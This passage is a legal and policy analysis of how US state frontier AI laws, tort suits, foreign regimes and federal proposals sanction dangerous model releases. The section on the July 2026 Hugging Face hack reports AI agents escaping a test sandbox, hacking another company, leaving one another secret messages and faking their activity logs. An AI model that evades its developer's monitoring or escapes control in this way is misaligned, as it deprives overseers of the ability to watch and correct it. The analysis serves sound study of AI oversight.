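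OpenAI also argues that the cases belong in British Columbia. In a filing quoted by Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, it wrote that the province's interest "far outweighs California's generalized interest" in regulating local companies. If the judge agrees, the families could face the Canadian limits they were trying to avoid. She was due to hear that motion on 17 December. The suits have already forced some disclosure, before any ruling on liability. On 3 December the judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's conversations sealed and ordered most of them into the public record, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

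OpenAI is fighting similar claims over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In late November, the company asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too.

Claimants have done fairly well in the earlier cases that produced a decision. After a 14-year-old Florida boy killed himself, his mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbot had allegedly asked whether he had a plan for suicide. The company argued that product liability does not apply to services or ideas. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that a federal judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025 and declined to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech. Google, which had allegedly helped launch the service,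 and the two founders also stayed in the case. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided the claims and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the commentator Robby Starbuck sue Google over AI output that falsely accused him of serious crimes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) notes that at this stage Delaware requires only that the alleged facts be conceivable, so the ruling is weak evidence that he will win.

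The most useful verdict comes from a social media case. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing features that harmed a young user, and awarded millions of dollars. The judge upheld the verdict on 9 June. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, she distinguished between liability for content, which the First Amendment may bar, and liability for a product's design. Meta expects to win on appeal.

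None of these decisions concerns a developer that broke a frontier AI law. They suggest that judges will let juries hear claims about how a company designed its AI product, but they are much weaker evidence about whether claimants will keep any money they win.

### The suit to freeze new models

Four nonprofit groups have tried to use private law before a catastrophe happens. On 12 November 2026 the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. They want a judge to bar the five companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. According to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*, the order they seek would also stop work on systems built to improve themselves without human oversight.

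The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies' practices amount to a public nuisance. Since 2004 a private claimant under that law, unlike an attorney general, must have lost money or property. Presumably to meet this requirement, the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harm, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation's diverted staff time can count as such a loss.

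The groups can win only an injunction and the return of money the companies took from them under this law, not damages. No court had ordered anything by mid-November, and existing chatbots were unaffected.

I expect this suit to fail in its present form because it would have one judge halt the main work of five companies, whether or not each has broken a specific rule. A narrower suit would have a better chance. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce a banking statute even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under it. A customer who lost money because a developer broke its own framework could try to enforce SB 53 the same way, and ask for an injunction against only the release involved.

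### Where private suits fall short

People can claim damages only after an injury. The risk of an attack, however large, is not enough, so the prospect of damages affects the decision to release a model only if the developer expects to be sued afterwards.

Most of the disasters that legislators worry about would involve a criminal as well as a model, and a deliberate crime can break the chain of causation. But it usually doesn't when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Biological-weapons filters exist because somebody may ask a model for such a weapon, so a developer that leaves the filter out can't easily call the request unforeseeable. Its defence would be weaker than OpenAI's over Tumbler Ridge, where the main complaint is a failure to warn. It would be harder to resolve whether the attacker could have carried out the attack without the model, using textbooks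 or a competitor's product.

Free speech may be a bigger obstacle. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court protected the publisher of a mushroom guide after two readers lost their livers because of its errors. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), another appeals court let a murdered woman's family sue the publisher of a manual for hired killers, but that publisher had conceded that it meant criminals to use the book. The social media verdict helps claimants less than it first appears, because the jury was supposed to ignore content, while a model without a filter causes harm through what it tells people.

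Harm spread over many people is harder still to trace. If thousands of small firms lose a week's business in a cyberattack, few will be able to show which model the attackers used. California courts also generally refuse to award compensation for purely financial losses in negligence cases. The state's Supreme Court applied this rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) to local businesses that had lost trade when a gas leak drove residents out of the neighbourhood.

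Finally, a company can't pay more than it has, so the threat of damages stops growing once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it. At $10 million for each victim, an attack that killed 10,000 people would produce claims of $100 billion, five times D's annual revenue. D would go bankrupt, its shareholders would lose only their investment, and most of the victims' families would go largely unpaid.

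### Developer D before and after an attack

Before anyone is hurt, D faces little risk from private claimants. A customer who chose D's model because of the promised filter could ask for a refund, but would have to show that they had relied on the promise. Such a customer could also seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law.

Suppose that in March 2027 a man uses the model to help him make a toxin and kills 20 people in Los Angeles. The families have a strong claim. D itself put the dangerous model on the market, so it can't present the case as only a failure to protect strangers. Its framework shows that it knew what the filter was for, and the breach of SB 53 may create a presumption of negligence. D could hardly rebut that presumption by claiming that it had tried to obey the law. It would argue that the killer would have succeeded without the model, and its records of his conversations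 might show whether that is true.

At $10 million for each death, D would owe $200 million before any punitive damages. The maximum penalty under SB 53 for three violations is $3 million.

If the attack took place in Lyon, the new European directive would probably not apply, because D released the model in October 2026, before its starting date. A later update that substantially changed the model would count as a new product, and the directive would then apply.

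The families' claim would also survive if D had honestly deleted the filter requirement from its framework before the release. They would lose the presumption, but ordinary negligence doesn't require a broken promise. They could still show the jury the older version, in which D had written that this model was too dangerous to sell without the filter.

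## The case that current law leaves the release itself uncovered

Suppose Developer E, a competitor of Developer D, sells a model that is just as good at explaining biological weapons and also has no filter. Unlike D's safety framework, E's never promised one. The two models are equally dangerous, but D has broken California's SB 53 and E may well have complied with it.

The frontier statutes of California, New York and Illinois penalise a developer for failing to produce required documents, making false statements, failing to report incidents or breaking its own commitments. None of them prohibits releasing a dangerous model. California's legislature passed such a ban in 2024 and New York's passed one in 2025, but neither took effect.

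### The two abandoned bans

California's ban was part of SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in August 2024. According to the bill's official digest, a developer could not make a covered model available for commercial or public use "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". Critical harm meant, broadly, mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or a similarly grave disaster caused by a cyberattack or by a model acting with little human oversight. The ban also covered the developer's own use of the model, except to train it, reasonably evaluate it or comply with the law.

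"Unreasonable" would have worked much as it does in negligence, but without requiring an injury. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction by arguing that nobody should sell this model without a filter, whatever the developer had promised.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in PYMNTS's *Newsom Vetoes Controversial CA AI Bill*, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be equally or more dangerous. That is a reason to cover more models, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept a computing threshold and added a revenue threshold for its heavier duties. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, and dropped a requirement for independent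 audits starting in 2030. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the law's weakening to technology industry lobbying.

New York's first RAISE Act contained a similar ban on deploying a frontier model where this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

| Text | Rule for a release | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | No release that carries an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
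| RAISE Act, first version (New York, 2025) | No deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The legislature replaced it in March 2026, before it took effect |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | A transparency report by the day of deployment; large developers must also follow their own frameworks | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, current version | Nearly the same as SB 53, plus a disclosure statement on file | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

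SB 53's opening findings still partly reflect the older approach. In AGORA's copy, the legislature declares that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models". Findings can help a judge interpret a statute, but this one creates no duty that the Attorney General could enforce.

### The missing minimum standard

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, objects that SB 53 holds companies to their commitments without requiring those commitments to be any good. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, ARI argues that nothing in the act would prevent a company from writing, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant. ARI also points out that the act does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers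 in a model already on sale.

The first example, a page announcing that the company does nothing, probably goes a little too far. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The page contains no such protocols, so the Attorney General could treat it as non-compliant. But a very weak protocol would probably pass. E could promise to test its model once and to add protections only if the model can design a new pathogen without any human help. SB 53 contains no test for distinguishing a terrible threshold like this from a sensible one.

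The second example is harder to answer. A framework has to describe how the developer applies protections, but the developer's duty to apply them depends on what it wrote. If E's framework covers only dangers found before a release, E doesn't have to act on one it finds later. An audit of whether a company follows its framework would not necessarily help, because a company that follows a weak framework would pass.

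ARI recommended the RAISE Act as the better model because it still contained the ban. New York has since adopted a close copy of SB 53, so the objection now applies to the RAISE Act too. The objection applies much less to the EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks.

### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face hack

The hack of July 2026 was the first prominent test of SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents. It happened during internal testing, but the law defines an incident the same way whether or not the developer has released the model.

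Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without authorisation, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and nobody was physically hurt.
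2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The known losses were nowhere near the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control, but there was no injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

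Only the fourth category leaves much room for argument. Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through its elements in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They found the deception uncertain, because public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the exception for evaluations arguably did not apply, since OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive OpenAI. The exception is worded more narrowly than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests in describing the law as excluding this kind of evaluation altogether. Arnold and Llerena considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest element, because a hack with limited losses falls far short of mass injury.

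The evidence of deception became much stronger after Snow spoke. In late August, according to Mission Local, the research group METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks very much like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. The state could also have argued that the definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks, and that hundreds of agents had just taken part in one.

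The case would still not have been easy, because the legislature required the risk to increase "materially" and almost any improvement in hacking ability raises it a little. But by September the question was more evenly balanced than the official answer suggests. The Office of Emergency Services showed no sign of reconsidering. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

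According to Arnold and Llerena, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so the two states' laws would have raised the same doubt if they had been in force.

A report would also have given the state very little information. The form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use. The public can't request a copy, and from January 2027 will get only an anonymised annual summary.

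### Second thoughts in California

In July Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 a strong law. He said he had worked with Newsom on a bill that was "meaningful and impactful" and that the governor would sign. He was blunter by September, telling Mission Local that the people who had called the risks science fiction were wrong and that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the hack.

Wiener may be right, but SB 1047's reporting duty supports him better than its ban on unreasonable risk. The ban exempted reasonable evaluations, and OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation, so California would have had to show that the test itself was unreasonable. The reporting duty covered a model that acted on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. OpenAI's lawyers could still have disputed that the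 risk had increased. Wiener, who wrote both bills, was running for Congress when he made these remarks.

In early September Wiener joined the legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, in asking AI companies to negotiate a safety pact that third parties would verify. In a statement quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they said that a pact could not replace government action, but that the technology would probably advance faster than governments could respond.

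In August, OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53, which Engadget notes was a considerable change of position because the company had opposed SB 1047. Both the state's disclosure rules and its enforcement rules had missed the hack, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI proposed monitoring models that could get past another company's security, which would address the hack fairly directly, but it did not ask for any limit on releases.

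In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new proposals, including some from the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the resulting proposals, released on 18 November. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

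These recommendations do not bind developers yet. The shutdown power is for when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, so it would usually be used after a release. The baseline standards could matter more for E, but only if the legislature bans the release of models that fail them. Newsom had not called a special session by 26 November and had less than six weeks left in office, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026).

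### Models and harms outside the statutes

A company can use a dangerous model internally for a year without publishing a transparency report, because that duty begins only at deployment. Arnold and Llerena expect that developers' internal models will usually be more capable than their public ones and will sometimes run with fewer safeguards. California requires large developers to send it summaries of "any assessment" they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a reporting duty, without minimum requirements for the assessments, gives companies a reason to assess less.

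SB 53's revenue threshold also exempts some fast-growing or well-funded companies. The threshold is based on revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a company that takes in $300 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 doesn't become a large developer until January 2028. Until then, it needs no framework and faces no civil penalty under SB 53. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could stay below the threshold for longer. SB 1047 used training cost instead, generally covering models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have applied even to a rich company with no revenue.

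The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes many serious harms. An attack that would foreseeably kill 40 people is below the threshold, however likely it is. The definition leaves out information that a model gives out if people can already find it in substantially similar form from a source other than another such model. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

These limits also affect the duty to follow a framework, because SB 53 defines a framework as a document for managing catastrophic risk. If a developer promises in the same document to stop its model from helping with fraud, it could argue that this promise is not legally part of the framework. The Attorney General would then have to treat the broken promise as ordinary deception.

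### Open-weight releases

SB 53 puts the same duties on a developer that offers its model for download as on one that keeps the weights on its own servers, although the two approaches differ greatly in practice.

D's missing filter would normally be a separate program on D's servers that checks what customers ask and what the model answers. Someone who downloads a model can run it without that program. The developer can train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can train it further until it stops refusing, usually for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. The developer can't see what that user asks or cut off their access.

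Most of the sanctions depend on the developer controlling the model, and it loses that control on release because nobody can recall the copies. The emergency shutdown that California is considering would have the same limit. Disgorgement yields little if the company gave the model away. Fines and damages still work, at least if the developer has money and is within the court's reach.

A quick court order can make up for the absence of a release ban when a model is hosted, but with an open-weight model the law has to block the release before the upload, as SB 1047's ban would have done. The ban would have covered the original model and modified versions of it. The bill did not require a developer to be able to shut down copies outside its control.

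Critics of SB 1047 feared that it would end the open release of powerful models, because no developer can foresee everything a stranger might do with a modified copy. That would be a serious loss, since open weights let outside researchers study a model closely and let small companies build on it without depending on a supplier. A state ban would also do little about developers in other countries. Wiener himself told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", because anyone can already download countless open models, many from overseas. His point is strongest for models no more dangerous than those already available. A ban could still matter a great deal for the first open model that gives real help with a biological weapon.

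### The United Kingdom, South Korea and China

CSIS sees an emerging consensus that frontier regulation should focus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks. Three countries outside the EU have taken rather different approaches, and one of them controls releases.

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by September 2026. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the companies and has no power to block a release.

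Older British law can still punish deception severely. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. If D sold its model to British consumers while falsely claiming that the model had a filter, the maximum fine would be $2 billion. If E told its customers plainly that there was no filter, it would face little risk of a fine under that act.

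South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, comes closer to regulating the danger itself. Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the life of an AI system whose training exceeded a computing threshold. The implementing decree sets that threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, the same as California's. Under Article 40, the science ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it.

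South Korean law imposes a duty that might apply to E, but E could ignore the penalty. Article 43 caps the fine for disobeying such an order at 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which D takes in about every 30 seconds. A breach of Article 32 carries no fine until the company has disobeyed an order, and the ministry has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

China is the clearest example of a country that does control releases. Article 17 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice regulators treat this as a condition of launching a chatbot to the public, and they have registered hundreds of services. Under Article 21 they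 can order a provider to correct a violation, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

China's system shows that a government can check large numbers of models before release, but it is much weaker evidence that such checks would stop a biological attack. The technical standard that companies use for the assessment lists 31 risks under five headings, and these mostly concern forbidden political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights. Article 2 exempts companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer that only uploads weights for people abroad to download may therefore fall outside the filing rule.

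### The reply that evidence has to come first

Defenders of SB 53 answer that a legislature cannot sensibly ban dangerous releases until it knows how to recognise them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned, proposed a "trust but verify" approach. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. Scott Singer, later the lead writer of Carnegie's November 2026 report, made a similar case with Phillips-Robins when the law passed. Their *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025) calls SB 53 a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

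In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues warn against legislating too early. A release standard written in 2024 might have focused on whether a chatbot gives a novice instructions for making a toxin, and might easily have missed agents that break out of a test and attack another company. Firms would have spent money on passing the old test, and some officials would have mistaken a pass for safety. Ziosi and colleagues don't think disclosure will always be enough, though. They write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" and that many governments will want confidence in a model's testing before they allow its deployment. The report discloses that some contributors have since moved to organizations with a direct interest in the subject, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

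The argument works well against a detailed technical standard and less well against the two abandoned bans, which contained no such standard. What counts as an unreasonable risk can change with the evidence, just as reasonable care in medicine changes with new treatments. But a developer would have to judge the risk before release without knowing whether a court would later agree, and experts still disagree about how to measure a model's contribution to an attack. Some careful companies would hold back useful models, while a reckless one might release anyway and risk losing in court. ARI suggests letting an agency set and revise standards, which would give companies more warning but requires an agency that understands the technology.

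SB 53 has also produced less evidence than its defenders need. The public learned about the Hugging Face hack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI let outside researchers examine only 18 days, and they agreed not to investigate how effective its safeguards had been. The 2025 policy report itself said, in a passage ARI quotes, that transparency alone is insufficient, and it called for independent verification.

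Newsom's office replies that the state designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change. The November proposals are consistent with that, since California has moved from disclosure towards standards within about a year of the law's passage. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by about two years. If that is right, the evidence-first approach has delayed California's policy. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on what developers release before the standards arrive.

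### Developer E, which promised nothing

E has more than $500 million in revenue, so SB 53 requires it to have a framework. E publishes one with a very high threshold for biological risk, tests its model, finds that the model falls below the threshold and summarises all this accurately in its transparency report. It then sells the model without a filter. E has probably complied with SB 53, and from January 2027 it could probably do the same in New York, provided it explains its methods in enough detail. California could still sue for unfairness or public nuisance, but those claims are uncertain.

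SB 1047 would have put D and E in the same position. The Attorney General would have had to prove that selling either model without a filter created an unreasonable risk, and both companies could have pointed to other safeguards or argued that the model added little to what an attacker could do anyway. D's broken promise would have been helpful evidence against D, but E could not have used its silence as a defence.

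Under current law, D can also put itself in E's position by deleting the filter requirement from its framework before its next release. SB 53 requires D to publish a justification for the change, but the justification doesn't have to be sound.

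## The case that state sanctions should give way to federal or voluntary arrangements

If California adopted the emergency shutdown power that Newsom's office proposed in November 2026, the state could shut down a model used in all fifty states. President Trump's administration objects to giving any state that much influence. AI companies sell the same models nationwide, so on this view they should answer to one light set of national rules and keep most of the responsibility for safety themselves.

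In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump argues that fifty different regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that some states regulate beyond their own borders. He also says American companies are in a race with adversaries and must be free to innovate. At the signing, he added that one hostile state could block a company that needed every state's approval, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026).

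Another argument for federal arrangements is security. Federal agencies have intelligence about what foreign governments could do with a model, and they control exports. A state attorney general usually sees none of that intelligence.

These arguments apply less to the frontier statutes than to state AI law in general. California, New York and Illinois worked from one template, and none of them requires a developer to get its model approved before release. Start-ups below the revenue threshold face no civil penalty under the main clauses. Differences in penalties don't affect a company that complies. Differences in duties, such as New York's shorter deadline for incident reports, do add costs, but not much for a company with billions in revenue. These arguments would be stronger if states moved from requiring disclosure to setting safety standards, because a company could then face conflicting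 tests for the same model.

### How a state penalty could disappear

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. Congress can pre-empt state law expressly. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives the example of airline deregulation, when Congress barred states from controlling fares, routes and services.

A court can also find an implied conflict if a company can't obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. Such a conflict is hard to argue against SB 53 while there is no federal frontier AI statute. Finally, a court can strike down a state law that violates the Constitution, for example by restricting speech or unduly burdening trade between states.

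A president can use an executive order to instruct federal officials, but not to repeal a state law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not override Texas's rules on criminal appeals, even though Bush had issued it to carry out an international court's judgment. A developer that ignored SB 53 because of the December order would have no defence.

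### What the December order has achieved

The order sets federal officials five main tasks:

- The Attorney General must create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department must identify "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that have them.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models.
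- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when its own ban on deception overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.
- White House advisers must draft a pre-emption bill for Congress.

Under a less prominent clause, which could matter more for sanctions, agencies are to consider giving some grants only to states that sign a binding agreement not to enforce their AI laws while they receive the money. If California signed, SB 53 would remain law, but the state's Attorney General would have agreed not to enforce it. A state could challenge such a condition in court by arguing that Congress never authorised it.

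The Justice Department set up the task force on 9 January 2026, and the White House published its recommendations for legislation on 20 March. In April the department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado over a state law on discrimination by AI systems. In Fox News' *Trump DOJ jumps into Musk xAI court battle*, an official described this as the department's first constitutional challenge in an AI case. The department argued that Colorado violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintended discrimination while allowing some discrimination that promotes diversity.

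Colorado replaced the law on 14 May, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The suit may have contributed to that decision, but the governor had voiced doubts about the law since signing it in 2024. The suit set no precedent, and the equal-protection argument would not work against SB 53, which doesn't deal with discrimination. No federal suit against SB 53 or the New York and Illinois laws had come to light by the end of November 2026.

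xAI made a second argument against Colorado that would transfer better. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains that xAI accused the state of regulating conduct elsewhere, because the law covered any system affecting even one resident. The Supreme Court has made this harder to win. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), it rejected a challenge to California's rules on how farmers house pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. A developer could still try to show that SB 53's burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

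The Federal Trade Commission voted on 1 July to seek comments on its draft statement, more than three months after the order's deadline. The draft treats a law like Colorado's as pre-empted where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the Commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. Even if it had, SB 53 makes companies tell the truth about their safety practices, and it is hard to argue that such a requirement conflicts with a federal ban on deception. Cozen O'Connor's *Bipartisan AGs Urge FCC To Refrain From Preempting State AI Laws* (2026) reports that 23 attorneys general made a similar objection to the Federal Communications Commission, arguing that only Congress can decide whether to pre-empt state laws.

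### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement, with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

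Each company commits to four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and make sure that they don't hack other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and so will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee will oversee all of this and make sure the company fixes any problems.

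On paper, the accord goes further than SB 53 in one respect, because California's law doesn't require an outside audit. But the companies don't promise to hold back a model that fails. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A breach carries no legal penalty, though Trump called the accord "morally binding".

Supporters can answer that six rivals agreed to outside checks in a single day, while Congress had passed nothing. The signatories also wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. But if the accord replaced state sanctions, a company that broke its commitments would face only bad publicity and the president's displeasure.

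### Whether breaking the accord could be deception

Breaking a public promise can violate consumer law even if the promise was voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission has brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States.

The accord's wording could support a state's claim under consumer law. In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the companies speak of building "trust with customers and the public" and say they are committed to the controls. Zuckerberg posted that the commitments should give people more confidence in each laboratory's technology. A company might argue that this is political speech because it signed the accord at the White House. But California's Supreme Court took a broad view of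 commercial speech in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), when it let a claimant use consumer law against Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories.

Whether a broken promise counts as deception would depend largely on what the company promised. A company could again argue that the word "robust" is too vague to be false, but a promise to hire an outside auditor is specific enough to check. Even then, a promise about the future is usually deceptive only if the company never meant to keep it, so a company without an auditor could say that it still intends to hire one. A false statement that an auditor had already approved the controls would be much easier to punish. The nearest test is the deception claim in California's pending suit against OpenAI.

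A company that prefers voluntary commitments to state regulation may still face state sanctions under general consumer law for breaking those commitments, unless Congress displaces that law too. None of the main proposals appears to do so.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has twice refused to pre-empt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on them from a budget bill, and an attempt to pre-empt them through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

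The third attempt offered federal duties in exchange for limits on state law. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Large frontier developers would have faced independent audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A 30-day violation could have cost up to $30 million, whereas SB 53 sets no daily rate.

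Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The government would license independent organisations to examine developers. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the examiner would have to find a company's protocols rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. This would address the main gap in SB 53, because Developer E could no longer comply just by following a weak framework.

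The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which promotes this model, says that competing examiners could improve their methods faster than legislators can, and that the government could revoke the licence of any examiner whose work failed. Competition might also tempt examiners to be lenient to win customers, so the threat of losing a licence would have to be credible. OpenAI supports the audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

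| Proposal | Sanctions | Effect on state law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary can suspend or restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk"; civil or criminal penalties for not complying | Bars new state duties on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Introduced in the House in July 2026; Trahan was rewriting it in November |
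| AI Kill Switch Act | Up to $2 million a day; up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order | None reported | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| Senate negotiations between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar | Possible federal court role in blocking a release; other sanctions unsettled | Would stop states enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks | Still under negotiation in mid-September 2026 |

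The sanctions in the first row come from WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and those in the second from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. The Senate talks deal most directly with releases. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), negotiators also discussed tests by government auditors and a duty to take reasonable care. Trump suggested he would not sign new rules, saying existing authorities were adequate.

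It isn't clear how much of SB 53 the FRONTIER Act would displace. The federal bill bars "new" obligations, and California's obligations were in force before Obernolte introduced it. But Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office had said the June draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

The November elections may have made that question less important. Democrats won both chambers, and Trahan now wants to displace only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to this by 1 December. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new members take office in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, too few to override a veto on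 their own.

### What xAI's case in California could mean for SB 53

Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued to block it, using arguments that a developer could adapt against SB 53.

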